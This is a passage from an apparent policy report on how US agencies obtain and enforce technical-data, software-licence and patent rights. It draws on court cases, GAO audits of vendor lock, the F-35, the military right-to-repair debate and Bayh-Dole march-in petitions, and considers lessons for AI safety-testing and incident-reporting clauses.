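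The Court of Federal Claims took a similarly strict approach in *Raytheon Co. v. United States*, which Nash and Felder summarise. The government argued that Raytheon's lists of vendors were technical data because technical experts used them for technical tasks. The court looked instead at the nature of the information and held that the lists were not technical, since nobody could use them to design, make or operate a part. By the same reasoning, a bare list of AI incidents would not become technical data just because safety engineers need it, but an explanation of how the model failed would be more likely to qualify.

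### Exceeding a software licence

The Navy wanted staff to view its bases in three dimensions with a program from the German company Bitmanagement, and by 2012 it had paid for 119 licences. In emails, Bitmanagement accepted that the Navy would install the program widely, on the understanding that a tracking tool called Flexera would limit how many people used it at once. The Navy made the program available on more than 429,000 computers, but Flexera never monitored the part that ran in a web browser.

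The Court of Federal Claims inferred a licence from the emails and ruled for the government. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit agreed that a licence existed but held that it was conditional on tracking. A licensee that breaks an ordinary promise owes damages for breach of contract, but one that copies without meeting a condition has no permission and infringes the copyright. Courts presume that a term is a promise unless the parties clearly intended a condition. The judges found a condition here because they saw no other reason for Bitmanagement to allow mass copying free of charge.

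Bitmanagement asked for $85.9 million, or $200 per copy. The trial court awarded $154,400 plus delay costs, based on the licence it found the two sides would have negotiated for the Navy's actual use. The Federal Circuit upheld that award in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025).

A larger case, still open, concerns TETRA, a program from the company 4DD that was meant to connect military and veterans' health records. In 2013 the government licensed it for 64 processor cores and 50 users, with one backup copy allowed. The government had to monitor its own compliance because TETRA's built-in monitoring posed a security risk on government networks. The government's lead contractor then made thousands of unauthorised copies. In March 2015 the government paid about $1.7 million for 168 extra cores, but the negotiations had left out a test centre's copies, which an official had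 ordered staff to delete.

In *4DD Holdings, LLC v. USA*, 4DD sued the government for more than $5 billion. The Court of Federal Claims found that the government had exceeded its licence by 290,334 cores and 171,421 users. It also described officials who tried to hide the infringement by destroying evidence and misrepresenting what they had done. The court awarded 4DD $12.7 million and imposed about $1.1 million in sanctions for the destroyed evidence.

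In *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026), the Federal Circuit agreed that the trial court could calculate damages from an imagined negotiation instead of the listed prices. But it set aside part of the award because the trial court had misused hindsight and included damages that went beyond compensation. Lyskawa (2026) reports in *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award* that 4DD has asked the full court to reconsider.

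These cases suggest that an agency would risk a copyright claim if it tested an AI model beyond the terms of its licence. The copyright owner can recover compensation from the government but not punitive damages. If a small team ran unauthorised tests on a copy it already had, the award might be modest, though the developer could also claim breach of contract or refuse to renew. If the licence were conditional on nobody trying to bypass the model's safeguards, adversarial testing that involved copying the weights could infringe copyright. An agency should therefore get express permission to test.

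None of this helps an agency that has no copy of the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can close the agency's account without going to court. Both software companies also relied on the government to track use on networks they could not see, and the government failed to do so. An AI developer that knows this may be more reluctant to hand over weights.

### Losing a patent over a missing form

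In 1992 a small company, Campbell Plastics, agreed to develop parts of a protective mask for Army aircrews. Its contract contained the Bayh-Dole patent clause, which let the company keep its inventions if it disclosed them. It had to report each invention on a particular form within two months after the inventor described it in writing to the company's patent staff.

The company stated on its forms that it had made no inventions, but its drawings and progress reports repeatedly mentioned joining parts of the mask by sonic welding. In August 1997 it described the method to a patent lawyer. In April 1999 it received a patent and told the Army, which demanded ownership.

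Campbell Plastics replied that the Army had known about the invention all along. The Army admitted that one of its own reports, from June 1997, already contained enough detail for others to use the method. The Federal Circuit still upheld the loss of the patent in *Campbell Plastics Engineering & Mfg., Inc. v. Les Brownlee* (2004). The judges wanted officials to be able to rely on a single form instead of piecing an invention together from years of faxes. They insisted on the form even though they noted that it had no space for the technical description the clause required. An agency may choose not to take a patent in these circumstances, and the board reviews whether it used that discretion properly.

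This remedy, the harshest in any of these cases, enforces a duty to report. An agency could design an incident-reporting clause the same way, with a single form, a fixed deadline and a stated penalty. A developer could not then claim that an engineer's mention of a serious failure in a progress report counted as disclosure.

The penalty would be harder to copy, because Congress authorised the government to take inventions that companies fail to disclose but has given agencies no equivalent power over an AI model whose developer hides an incident. The agency would have to negotiate a remedy such as reduced payment.

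### When a court adds a missing clause

Officials sometimes leave a required clause out of a contract. In *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Army had cancelled a housing project at Fort Polk. The contract lacked the standard clause that lets the government terminate for its own convenience. The Court of Claims treated the contract as if it contained the clause, because regulations with the force of law required it. The builder therefore could not recover its expected profits.

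Courts now apply this rule, known as the Christian doctrine, only when regulations require the clause and the clause expresses a significant or deeply ingrained part of procurement policy. In *K-Con v. Secretary of the Army* (2018), the Federal Circuit used the doctrine to add clauses that require construction companies to provide performance and payment bonds.

The defence data clause at issue in the Boeing case meets the first condition because, as the Federal Circuit noted, the regulations require it in any contract under which a company will deliver non-commercial technical data. It arguably meets the second too, since Congress ordered the department to regulate these rights. The replacement clauses may be harder to read into a contract, because a company could argue that a class deviation lacks the legal force of a published regulation.

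An optional safety term would fail the first condition. No regulation requires an official to include the FAR paragraphs that let an agency order delivery of withheld data or show it to outside evaluators, so a court would have no basis for adding them to a contract. A court would also have no basis for adding a negotiated right to fine-tune a model for testing or a three-day deadline for incident reports, and it could not know which version of such a term the parties would have accepted.

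Making a safety clause mandatory would help, but perhaps not immediately, because a company could argue that a new AI clause does not yet express a deeply ingrained policy. Even if a court read a missing data-rights clause into a contract, an agency that forgot to order the weights would still not receive them.

### Delay, settlement and untested questions

Litigation over data rights is slow compared with the life of an AI model. The five main disputes took between three and eleven years to reach their latest appeal ruling, and in two of them the court sent issues back for further decisions.

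| Dispute | Starting point | Latest appeal ruling | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's notices | Officer's decisions, July 2017 | December 2020; one issue sent back | About 3 years 5 months |
| Campbell Plastics' patent | Appeal to the board, March 2001 | November 2004 | About 3 years 8 months |
| FlightSafety's notices | Formal challenge, February 2020 | February 2025 | 5 years |
| Bitmanagement's software | Lawsuit, July 2016 | January 2025 | About 8 years 6 months |
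| 4DD's software | Lawsuit, August 2015 | July 2026; damages partly sent back | Almost 11 years |

These disputes were probably among the slower ones, because most end before an appeal. Settlements leave little public record, so the rulings cannot show how often agencies give up a right to avoid a dispute or how often companies quietly remove a notice.

In August 2025 the full Federal Circuit ruled against Percipient.ai, an AI company that had challenged how an intelligence agency was meeting its software needs. Blank Rome's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Interested Party Status* explains that only actual or prospective bidders with a direct economic interest may bring such protests. A safety organisation that was not bidding therefore could not protest an agency's failure to ask for testing rights.

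In March 2026 the same court rejected claims by HealtheState over medical software for Army veterinarians. The company had not clearly stated the basis and amount of its contract claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Software Company Loses Bid to Revive Contract, Copyright Claims* (2026). *Lack Of Valid Copyright Sinks Claims Against Government, Federal Circuit Agrees* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the company also failed to show valid copyright registrations. An AI developer that accuses an agency of misusing its model could lose for the same reasons before a court considers what the licence allows.

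None of these decisions concerned access for safety testing. Litigation over AI suppliers' use restrictions raises a different question, which is what the government may do with a model. An agency with unlimited rights could justify a test by citing the wording of those rights, which covers any purpose. An agency with only restricted rights would have no close precedent on whether its testers may fine-tune a model or examine its internal workings.

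## What audits show about how the government has used data rights

Few disputes over data rights reach a court, so audits are a better guide to how officials use these rights day to day. The most detailed recent audit is GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), which covers five weapon systems in service. From March 2024 to September 2025, auditors read each programme's plans and contracts and interviewed its managers and maintenance staff. All five programmes depended on manufacturers for some repairs because they lacked technical data or the right to use it, a condition called vendor lock. The table shows four of these programmes; the fifth is the F-35 fighter.

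| Programme | What it lacked | Reported effect | What officials tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/A-18 fighter | Rights to radio-frequency cables, sought for over a decade | Mechanics take cables from grounded aircraft | Bought a full design package with the last aircraft |
| Littoral Combat Ship | Data and rights for many parts, including engines | One crane repair waited two and a half weeks for the manufacturer to attend | Contracted directly with parts makers |
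| Stryker armoured vehicle | Unlimited rights in the base vehicle | A support contract without competition, worth about $534 million over five years | Favoured bidders who offered more data rights when buying a new gun system |
| Virginia-class submarine | Rights in certain components | Mechanics take parts from other submarines when spares are late | Planned to stock parts that take long to obtain |

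GAO picked these programmes from a pool that it and others had already linked to data-rights problems, so the sample can't show how common vendor lock is. The auditors also didn't compare the five with similar programmes that had bought complete data, which would have helped to show how much time or money the data saves. The audit is better evidence of how the problems arise, because officials from every military department described similar problems.

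A wider survey suggests that the problems are common. The Defense Department sent it to more than 200 programmes in sustainment, the years when equipment is in use and needs upkeep, and reported the results in 2022. According to GAO, half of those that replied had gaps in data or rights that hindered competition or in-house repair, and most could not overcome the barriers they met. These are officials' own accounts, and some may have blamed contractors for not supplying data that the government had never ordered.

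### Rights without an order

Contracting officers have often failed to order data because they believed the standard rights clauses already required delivery, according to *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data*, a commentary by the law firm Burr & Forman.

The mistake is easy to miss at first, because the contract grants broad rights and nobody in government needs the drawings while the manufacturer does the repairs. The missing drawings become a problem when an agency wants to do the work itself or hire another firm, which may be ten years later. By then the period for deferred ordering has often run out, and the manufacturer can set whatever price it likes or refuse to sell.

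Nobody seems to know how many contracts have this defect. GAO asked the five programmes to identify the contracts under which they had bought technical data and the lists covering its delivery, but not all could provide enough information for GAO to complete its analysis.

On 21 November 2025 the department replaced its 1993 manual on acquiring contractors' data. The new manual tells officials to put the list of data deliverables in the solicitation, before companies bid. The department's own specialists had warned in 2014 about leaving the list out, and officials apparently still needed the instruction in 2025. The manual also covers other transactions, the type of agreement the department used with four leading AI developers in 2025. The law firm Burr & Forman expects the manual to give contractors clearer delivery requirements.

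That earlier guidance, *Better Buying Power*, recommends two precautions that would suit an AI contract. One is a priced option, which fixes the price of extra data or rights at the start and lets the agency decide later whether to buy. The other is a data accession list, a running index of the data a contractor has produced under the contract. For an AI model, the list could include test runs, training logs and saved versions of the weights. Without the list, an agency investigating an incident might not know which files to ask for.

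### Checking what arrives

Ordering data also creates work for the agency. One Stryker contract produced at least 1,274 data deliverables. Two of the five programmes had full-time staff to review deliveries, while officials in the other three did so alongside other duties. Officials on the submarine programme told GAO they do not check the markings on every item, and Stryker officials were unsure whether anyone had reviewed everything they received.

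In the F/A-18 programme, two people check 5% of the items in each delivery and send the whole delivery back if they find an error. They reject 80% of deliveries because the contractor has marked items improperly.

The share of documents with errors could be far below 80%. If 3% of all documents had a bad marking, reviewers who sampled 50 would find at least one error about 78% of the time. The 80% figure does show how often a small defect can hold up a large delivery. Corrections can take months or years. After the Federal Circuit's 2020 ruling on Boeing's notices, F/A-18 officials wrote new contract language on markings, which they say has made deliveries simpler.

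Poor records can also make the government pay twice for the same rights. An Air Force software tool that searches old contracts helped the F-15 programme find that the government already had full rights to a troublesome part. The same tool saved the Global Hawk drone programme an estimated $1.75 million in staff time. By February 2025, however, only the team that built the tool could access it, because no single programme wanted to fund a tool that served all of them.

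An AI contract could have the same problem. If a developer sent an agency monthly incident reports and test results for every model update, someone with technical training would have to read them and notice what was missing. An agency without such staff could hold broad rights to the files but leave them unread.

Companies also have to identify the data they want to restrict, mark it, and keep records that justify the restriction. PolicyRisk's *Defense Department Reviews Technical Data Rights Paperwork* (2026) reports the department's estimate that 46,534 businesses submit about 427,717 responses a year, which take 703,325 hours in total. The average is a modest 15 hours or so per business, but the hours probably differ greatly between a firm with one simple product and the maker of a fighter aircraft. The estimate covers only paperwork, not the cost of disputes or any sales a company loses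 when a competitor receives its data.

### The F-35

The F-35 is the Defense Department's most expensive weapon system. The armed forces operate more than 800 F-35s and expect to spend $1.6 trillion sustaining the fleet over its lifetime. Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft and leads its upkeep with the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney.

In the past the department often left the long-term support of its weapons to contractors. *Who Controls the Wrench*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that acquisition rules encouraged this, so manufacturers often controlled the data needed for repairs. A programme that expected its contractor to do the repairs had little reason to buy detailed repair data. In 2014 GAO found that the F-35 programme had no intellectual property strategy and recommended that it write one. The programme issued its strategy in July 2025.

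The F-35 programme has some broad technical data, but an F-35 official told GAO that workers at depots, the industrial workshops that carry out major overhauls, may lack the rights they need to make repairs without the manufacturers. For example, the aircraft has significant corrosion that military mechanics can't repair on their own because they lack the technical data. They have to wait for contractors, and there are too few to keep up.

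Lockheed Martin and other contractors officially deliver data to the government as fixed copies from their own systems, and one official said these copies are often out of date by the time the programme reviews them. To see current data, staff have to log in to the contractors' systems under an access agreement. An agency that received a copy of an AI model's weights could also end up with an outdated version if the developer kept updating the one in use.

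The programme has since tried to buy the data it lacks piece by piece. In March 2025 it was acquiring an illustrated breakdown of the aircraft's parts, and it is obtaining data so that military mechanics can do more repairs. In 2023 GAO had recommended that the Navy and Air Force work out which critical data they needed, what it would cost and when they would get it. By March 2026 the department had set up teams to manage the transfer of support work from contractors, but GAO still considered the recommendation only partly addressed.

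Meanwhile, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of time that F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025. The share of time they could fly all of their missions fell from 38% to 25%. The programme's new plan for restoring readiness needs $13.7 billion more through fiscal year 2031 than the department had previously planned.

That sum covers more than the missing data. Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that only about $2.2 billion is for the new plan. The remaining $11.5 billion or so covers the gap between what the services had budgeted and what upkeep of the aircraft requires. GAO lists access to technical data and industry's limited capacity among the risks to the plan, and spare parts are also a large part of the problem. No published figure separates the cost of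 the missing data from the rest.

The programme has also paid its contractor hundreds of millions of dollars in incentive fees since 2020 to improve readiness, but the fees have not worked. GAO found that contractors could earn them for performance that did not match what the services required. An agency would waste money in the same way if it paid an AI developer a bonus for passing a safety test but set the pass mark too low.

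### Bargaining power before and after the award

The Army's Stryker vehicle offers the closest thing to a comparison within one programme. When the Army chose a company to fit a new 30-millimetre gun turret to the Stryker, it gave higher ratings to bidders who offered broader data rights, and it obtained a complete design package for the turret and its integration. The Army has repeatedly tried and failed to acquire unlimited rights for the base vehicle, which General Dynamics makes, and now pays the company for technical support under the $534 million contract.

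The comparison is imperfect, because a turret is a smaller purchase than a whole vehicle and the winning bidder may have recovered the value of the rights through its price. But it fits the view of officials across the department, who told GAO that their options shrink once production ends. The F/A-18 programme, for example, obtained its design package while it still had a last batch of aircraft to order. Upgrades can also reopen negotiations, and Stryker officials have acquired some data through engineering changes.

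Congress has tried to move the bargaining earlier. A law dating from 2017 requires the department, as far as practicable, to negotiate a price for technical data before it selects a contractor to develop, produce or sustain a major weapon system. But officials may not know at that stage what they will need decades later. Asking for everything raises the price and leads some companies to refuse to bid, while officials who ask for too little may have to buy the rest from a company with no competitors. In the 2022 survey, nearly half of respondents said the price proposed for data or rights was not fair and reasonable.

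AI models are replaced much sooner than fighter aircraft, so an agency may get a new chance to negotiate every year or two. That helps only if the agency could realistically switch suppliers. An agency that has built its daily work around one developer's model could end up in the same position as the Army with the base Stryker.

### Too few specialists and no shared memory

Negotiating these terms takes expertise that the department has struggled to build. Its IP Cadre, a small group of specialists, advises programmes on intellectual property. In 2021 GAO found that the group's funding and staffing were uncertain and that the department lacked people who could put a value on intellectual property. Officials without that skill can't easily tell whether a contractor's price is reasonable. By September 2025 the department had carried out three of GAO's four recommendations. It had yet to fully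 carry out the fourth, which asked for guidance on identifying the staff who would benefit most from training.

Four of the five programmes in the 2025 audit had written an intellectual property strategy, but none of the strategies contained every element that department policy requires. GAO found that the department's newer guidance focuses on early-stage programmes and contains little for those already in sustainment.

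The department has had trouble keeping what it learns. Congress ordered a panel of government and industry members to review the rules on technical data. In November 2018 the panel recommended a pilot programme to test ways of evaluating intellectual property when planning purchases and choosing suppliers. The pilot ran from 2021 to 2023. It conducted the survey of more than 200 programmes and published case studies, including one on the Stryker turret purchase. Programme staff wanted more case studies, and the pilot recommended a permanent collection of them, but data collection stopped when the pilot ended. Two years later the department still had no formal process for collecting and sharing these lessons, though it agreed with GAO's recommendation to create one.

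### Repair, competition and safety

In nearly every example the auditors give, officials wanted data to repair equipment, find another supplier or cut costs. *Army launches 'night court' review of weapons systems* (Seck, 2026) describes a wider Army review of its weapons that also aims for more in-house repair. GAO's 2025 audit contains no case of a programme using data rights to obtain accident reports, hazard analyses or a manufacturer's safety test results. The auditors were asking about maintenance, so they could have missed such cases. A contract can also list safety documents as deliverables without any dispute over rights.

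The licence that the F/A-18 programme negotiated for its design package favours the manufacturer on safety-critical parts, making data about them harder to share than data about ordinary parts. The licence sorts the data into three groups. The government may share the first group with anyone. For the second, the manufacturer has the first right to do any work that involves a new part or a critical safety item, and the government may give the data to another firm only if the manufacturer declines.

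The third group consists of 20 system specifications, which a few officials may view on request when a need arises. The manufacturer is now removing sensitive details from them so that the programme can use them under the second group's terms. This could be a useful model for AI. A developer that refused to hand over its internal safety tests might still let a few named officials read them, and then prepare a redacted version for outside experts.

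### The fight over repair data in Congress

Since 2024, members of Congress have tried to solve the problem through legislation instead of contract by contract. They have tried to put what is usually called a military "right to repair" into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill.

Section 828 of the defence bill for fiscal year 2025 would have applied a right to repair to defence contracts. Regulatory Oversight's *Contractors Oppose the Right to Repair Mandate Proposed Under NDAA 2025* (2024) describes industry groups' opposition. For fiscal year 2026, both chambers passed versions with White House support, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed military right to repair plan stripped from Congress' final defense bill*. The measure would have required contractors to give the Pentagon the technical data it needed for in-house repairs. The Intercept's *Congress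 Quietly Kills Military “Right to Repair”* (2025) reports that negotiators dropped it from the final text after defence companies held meetings on Capitol Hill. The Senate cleared the bill by 77 votes to 20 in December 2025. As a compromise, the Pentagon must build a digital inventory of its weapon systems' technical data, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), which may at least help officials see what data they already have.

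Opponents make two main arguments. The first is that companies will invest less of their own money in defence technology, much of which also has commercial uses, if they can't protect the results. *Defense Right-to-Repair Proposals Shouldn’t Compromise IP, Innovation, or Safety* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, makes this argument and calls the 2026 proposals "a solution in search of a problem". The argument is stronger for the leading AI developers, which depend far less on government money than defence contractors do and could turn down government contracts.

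The other argument is that missing data is not the main cause of poor readiness. Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon's "Right to Repair" Crusade* cites a GAO study of Army ground combat vehicles in which parts shortages were the leading cause. For the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, they accounted for 70% of the shortfall. This is a fair caution against blaming intellectual property for every grounded aircraft, but intellectual property restrictions can also contribute to parts shortages. The F/A-18 is short of cables partly because only one company has the rights to make them.

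Supporters tried again in 2026. In July the Marine Corps' second-in-command wrote that contractors' limits on repair data were causing "significant" problems, according to Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026). By then the House Armed Services Committee had adopted a bipartisan amendment to the bill for fiscal year 2027. Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026) reports that the amendment would let the department obtain government purpose rights in technical data and software unless the contractor showed that it needed tighter restrictions. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would allow troops to repair their own equipment in urgent conditions and make contractors justify restrictions on technical data. Companies already have to prove that a challenged restriction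 is valid, so the Senate bill's justification requirement would matter most if it removed the presumption that companies paid to develop their commercial products.

The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. A 50–46 vote failed to bring the Senate's version to the floor, and by 18 September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a final text, according to POGO (2026), a watchdog group that campaigns for the repair provisions. In late October, *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) still described the issue as contentious.

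If the House's default became law and covered AI models, an agency that held a model's weights could share them with outside testers without negotiating for that right, but it would still have to order delivery of the weights first.

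## March-in rights: the petitions and why all were refused

An agency that forgot to order repair data has to bargain with the manufacturer for it. For patents on publicly funded inventions, the Bayh-Dole Act gives the agency march-in rights automatically. If the owner refuses to license the invention to someone else, the agency can issue the licence itself. According to GAO, agencies have received about a dozen requests to do this since 1980 and have turned down every one.

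### The four grounds

March-in rights apply only to a "subject invention", one that a funding recipient conceived or first made to work under a federal funding agreement. Only the agency that provided the money can use these rights. Under the U.S. Code's *March-in rights* section, that agency must find that at least one of four grounds applies.

| Ground | What the agency must find | Does the statute suspend the decision during appeals? |
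|---|---|---|
| Practical application | The owner has not taken effective steps to bring the invention into use, or is not expected to within a reasonable time | Yes |
| Health or safety | Action is necessary to relieve a health or safety need that the owner and its licensees do not reasonably satisfy | No |
| Public use | The owner and its licensees do not reasonably meet requirements for public use in federal regulations | Yes |
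| US manufacture | The owner never obtained a required promise to manufacture substantially in the United States and has no waiver, or an exclusive licensee broke the promise | No |

The section mentions only inventions owned by small firms and non-profit organisations. Another part of the Act requires agencies to reserve the same power in funding agreements with larger companies.

Most of the arguments have been about price, which the four grounds do not mention. The Act defines practical application as putting an invention to use and making its benefits available to the public "on reasonable terms". Some petitioners argue that a very high price is not a reasonable term. The Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2024) explains their opponents' view that a product on sale meets this definition at any price.

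### The procedure

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes the regulations under the Act. The one on procedure, eCFR's *Exercise of march-in rights*, sets out these steps:

1. The agency writes to the funding recipient, which the rules call the contractor, describes the information that concerns it and asks for an informal consultation. If the contractor does not answer within 30 days, the agency may go ahead without one.
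2. After a consultation, the agency has 120 days to start a formal proceeding or tell the contractor in writing that it will not.
3. To start the proceeding, the agency sends a written notice to the contractor and to any exclusive licensee it knows of. The notice gives the facts and names the fields of use in which the agency may require a licence.
4. The contractor or licensee has 30 days to object. If the objection raises a genuine dispute over important facts, an official holds a fact-finding hearing at which the contractor can bring lawyers and question witnesses.
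5. Both sides then have 30 days to comment on the official's findings, and the contractor may ask for oral argument.
6. The head of the agency, or a delegate, decides within 90 days of the fact-finding or the oral argument, whichever ends later. If the agency misses this deadline, the proceeding lapses and the agency can't march in later on the same facts and reasons.
7. A contractor, inventor or licensee that loses has 60 days to petition the Court of Federal Claims.

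An agency that used all the time allowed would take 300 days, not counting the appeal or the hearing, which has no deadline. If nobody disputed the facts, it could finish in two or three months.

Under the statute, a march-in decision on health or safety grounds takes effect at once, even if the owner appeals, but the regulation suspends unfavourable decisions on any ground until the appeals are over. An agency facing an urgent danger would therefore have to wait for the courts unless NIST first changed the regulation. Congress seems to have wanted urgent cases to move faster, since the statute suspends decisions on only two of the four grounds during appeals.

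Under the regulation, only the contractor is entitled to the informal consultation. NIST revised this step in 2023. Its *Rights to Federally Funded Inventions and Licensing of Government Owned Inventions* (2023) records that some commenters asked NIST to let exclusive licensees attend, and others worried that the talks would become adversarial. If a university had licensed an AI patent exclusively to a developer, the funding agency could hold its first talks without the developer.

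### Four petitions

No agency keeps a public list of march-in petitions. Knowledge Ecology International, an advocacy group that has filed several, dates the first to 1997, seventeen years after the Act. Most have gone to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and concerned the price of drugs or other medical technology. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the research arm of HHS, had received and refused six by 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016).

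**CellPro** filed the first petition after a jury found that it had infringed patents held by Johns Hopkins University. CellPro sold the Ceprate system, which separated stem cells from bone marrow for transplants. The Johns Hopkins patents covered competing technology, and the university had licensed them to other companies. CellPro asked for a march-in licence so that it could keep selling its system. Birch Bayh, the former senator who had co-written the Act, was one of its advocates.

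NIH refused within about five months. It found that Hopkins and its licensee, Baxter, were taking effective steps to bring their own device to patients, and it did not want to intervene in the market on behalf of one company. Knowledge Ecology International's *Bayh-Dole cases involving royalty free or march-in rights* attributes to the refusal both CellPro's bankruptcy and the loss of a device that some cancer doctors preferred. CellPro also owed damages for infringement, so the refusal may not have been the only cause of the bankruptcy. The group credits the petition with getting NIH to stop Hopkins from enforcing an injunction against the Ceprate system until regulators had approved the rival device.

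**Norvir.** In December 2003 Abbott raised the US price of Norvir, an HIV drug it had developed partly with an NIH grant, about fivefold. Essential Inventions, a non-profit, petitioned NIH the next month, and NIH refused in the summer of 2004. According to Pink Sheet's *Norvir Exclusivity Is Safe; NIH Says "March-In" Test Is Availability, Not Price*, NIH found that Abbott had met the Act's requirements by making the drug available, and that drug pricing was a matter for Congress. Abbott kept the higher price for private buyers, though it had exempted some government programmes from the start.

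**Fabrazyme.** Genzyme made Fabrazyme, a treatment for the rare inherited condition Fabry disease, under a patent owned by the Mount Sinai School of Medicine. In 2009 a virus contaminated Genzyme's factory, and the company began rationing the drug. In August 2010, patients on reduced doses asked NIH to license other manufacturers.

NIH refused that December. Another manufacturer would have needed years of testing before it could sell its version, so a licence would not have relieved the shortage in time. Genzyme continued to ration the drug while it repaired its production, and began using a new factory in 2012.

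The patients had a strong claim under the health-or-safety ground because the only licensed supplier was not meeting their urgent medical need. They lost because other companies could not have supplied the drug quickly even with permission to use the patent.

**Xtandi.** Between 2016 and 2021, patients and campaigners petitioned HHS and the Defense Department several times about Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost as much as $178,000 a year without insurance. The two departments had funded the University of California research that led to three patents on the drug. One person told GAO that Xtandi cost some American patients about $190,000 in 2022, while patients in other rich countries paid $30,000 to $57,000.

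HHS refused the last of these petitions in March 2023. It noted that Xtandi was widely available, and it doubted that march-in would lower the price, given how long a proceeding would take and how little time remained on the patents, which were due to expire between May 2026 and August 2027. The original sellers kept the drug on the market throughout.

### The stalled guidance on price

Two administrations have tried to settle whether price can justify march-in, and they favored opposite answers. In January 2021, at the end of President Trump's first term, NIST proposed a rule that would have barred agencies from marching in solely because of a product's price. NIST received more than 81,000 comments and dropped the provision from the final rule in 2023.

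In December 2023, under President Biden, NIST published draft guidance that treated price as one factor an agency could consider. GAO notes that the two positions are compatible, since price can be a factor without being enough by itself. The guidance would not bind agencies even if NIST finalized it.

Under the draft, price could matter to two of the grounds. For practical application, an agency could ask whether the seller was offering the product on unreasonable terms. For health or safety, it could ask whether the seller had set an "extreme and unjustified" price to exploit a need, for instance by raising it suddenly during a disaster. NIST did not define an unreasonable price. Two of the draft's eight hypothetical cases discuss price, and they concern water purification and respiratory masks in a public health emergency. The three cases about drugs do not discuss price, although drugs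 had caused most of the argument.

The draft drew more than 51,000 public comments, and NIST revised it in 2024. *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the administration had not withdrawn the draft as of October 2025. By December 2025 NIST still had no timetable for finishing it. Officials told GAO that there was too little agreement among agencies and outside groups, and that the new administration's priorities had to be considered.

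### The letter to Harvard

On 8 August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard University, which was already fighting the administration over research funding. He accused the university of reporting inventions late, failing to favour US industry and failing to bring inventions into use. He announced a review of Harvard's federally funded patents and asked for a list of them by 5 September, with details of how the university had licensed each one.

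The law firm MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause* explains that Lutnick threatened Harvard with two different actions. One was march-in, which would give other companies licences while Harvard kept the patents. The other was to take ownership of inventions that Harvard had not reported or claimed on time. Losing ownership is the harsher penalty, and the Army has used it before, to take a patent from Campbell Plastics. A rule change in Trump's first term removed a time limit on the government's power to reclaim such inventions.

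According to the law firm Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited*, only the agency that funded an invention can march in on it, and no funding agency appeared to have started a proceeding. The Commerce Department funds some research, but it could not carry out Lutnick's march-in threat against an invention that only NIH had paid for. Universities also already use a federal database, iEdison, to report much of the information he requested. The firm therefore suspected that he might have meant the letter mainly to pressure Harvard.

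Lisa Ouellette, a Stanford law professor who studies patents, told Higher Ed Dive that the government had offered no legal theory and that the motive seemed political. Justin Mendoza, who works for a group that supports march-in for drugs, objected that Lutnick had not identified any product that was overpriced or in short supply. A Harvard spokesperson called the action "retaliatory" in a statement to MLex and said the university was committed to complying with the Act.

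By October 2026, fourteen months later, there was no public sign that the letter had led to a formal march-in notice, a compulsory licence or a transfer of ownership. In February 2026 GAO still reported that no agency had ever exercised march-in rights. *3 Takeaways From the Harvard v. Trump Appeal Hearings* (Moody, 2026) reports that Harvard and the administration argued in a federal appeals court that October over research funding and the enrolment of international students. From the outside, the patent review appears to have stalled, though it may have continued privately, because the early steps need no public announcement.

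Lutnick also wanted the government to receive half the profit from university patents. Zhang reports that soon after he explained this in a September 2025 interview, NIST issued a call for research proposals under which winners might have to share revenue with the department. March-in would not have raised that money, so the department turned to the terms of new awards. An agency that wanted safety tests could also require them in the terms of new awards.

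### Why agencies have never marched in

No court has ever reviewed a march-in decision, and because agencies have refused every petition, nobody can compare inventions they marched in on with similar ones they left alone. The evidence is mainly refusal letters, patent data and the opinions of people involved. Several explanations for the refusals are plausible, but they fit some cases better than others.

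#### Narrow grounds

According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH has refused every price petition because it holds that a high price alone does not justify march-in if patients can get the product. These refusals are direct evidence that agencies read the grounds for march-in narrowly, but weaker evidence that the grounds themselves are narrow, since "reasonable terms" could plausibly include price and no court has ruled on the phrase.

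This explanation does not fit the Fabrazyme petition well. The drug shortage came close to being an unmet health need in the plain sense of the term, but a licence would have come too late to relieve it.

Agencies may also have little need to march in on the practical-application ground, because universities can act first. University officials told GAO that their licences usually set deadlines for developing and selling the invention. If a company misses them, the university can end the licence and find another company.

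#### Proving that public money paid

Before an agency can march in, it has to show that its money led to the invention. Patents are supposed to disclose federal funding, but GAO has found that some omit it or name the wrong agreement. Investigators may have to search scientific papers and grant records to find the link.

A product can also depend on several patents, and march-in applies only to the publicly funded ones. HHS researchers found 63 drug products with at least one unexpired patent that disclosed federal funding. Only 13 were covered solely by such patents. For the other 50, a competitor with a march-in licence could still infringe a private patent.

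In a wider study that GAO summarises, Ouellette and Bhaven Sampat found that 68 of the 883 new drugs approved from 1985 to 2022 had at least one patent disclosing federal funding. Only 18 drugs, or 2%, had such disclosures in all their patents. These figures help explain why march-in could affect few drugs, but the agencies refused to use it in the four cases above mainly for other reasons.

#### Delay

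HHS gave delay as a reason in the Xtandi case, but delay explains the last refusal better than the earlier ones. HHS's estimate of the delay was reasonable for 2023, when a contested proceeding and an appeal could easily have used up most of the remaining patent life. When the first Xtandi petition arrived in 2016, the patents had about ten years left.

Agencies also control part of the delay. HHS took more than a year to answer the 2021 petition, a step that comes before any formal proceeding. The Commerce Department could shorten some cases by aligning its regulation with the statute so that health-or-safety decisions take effect during appeals.

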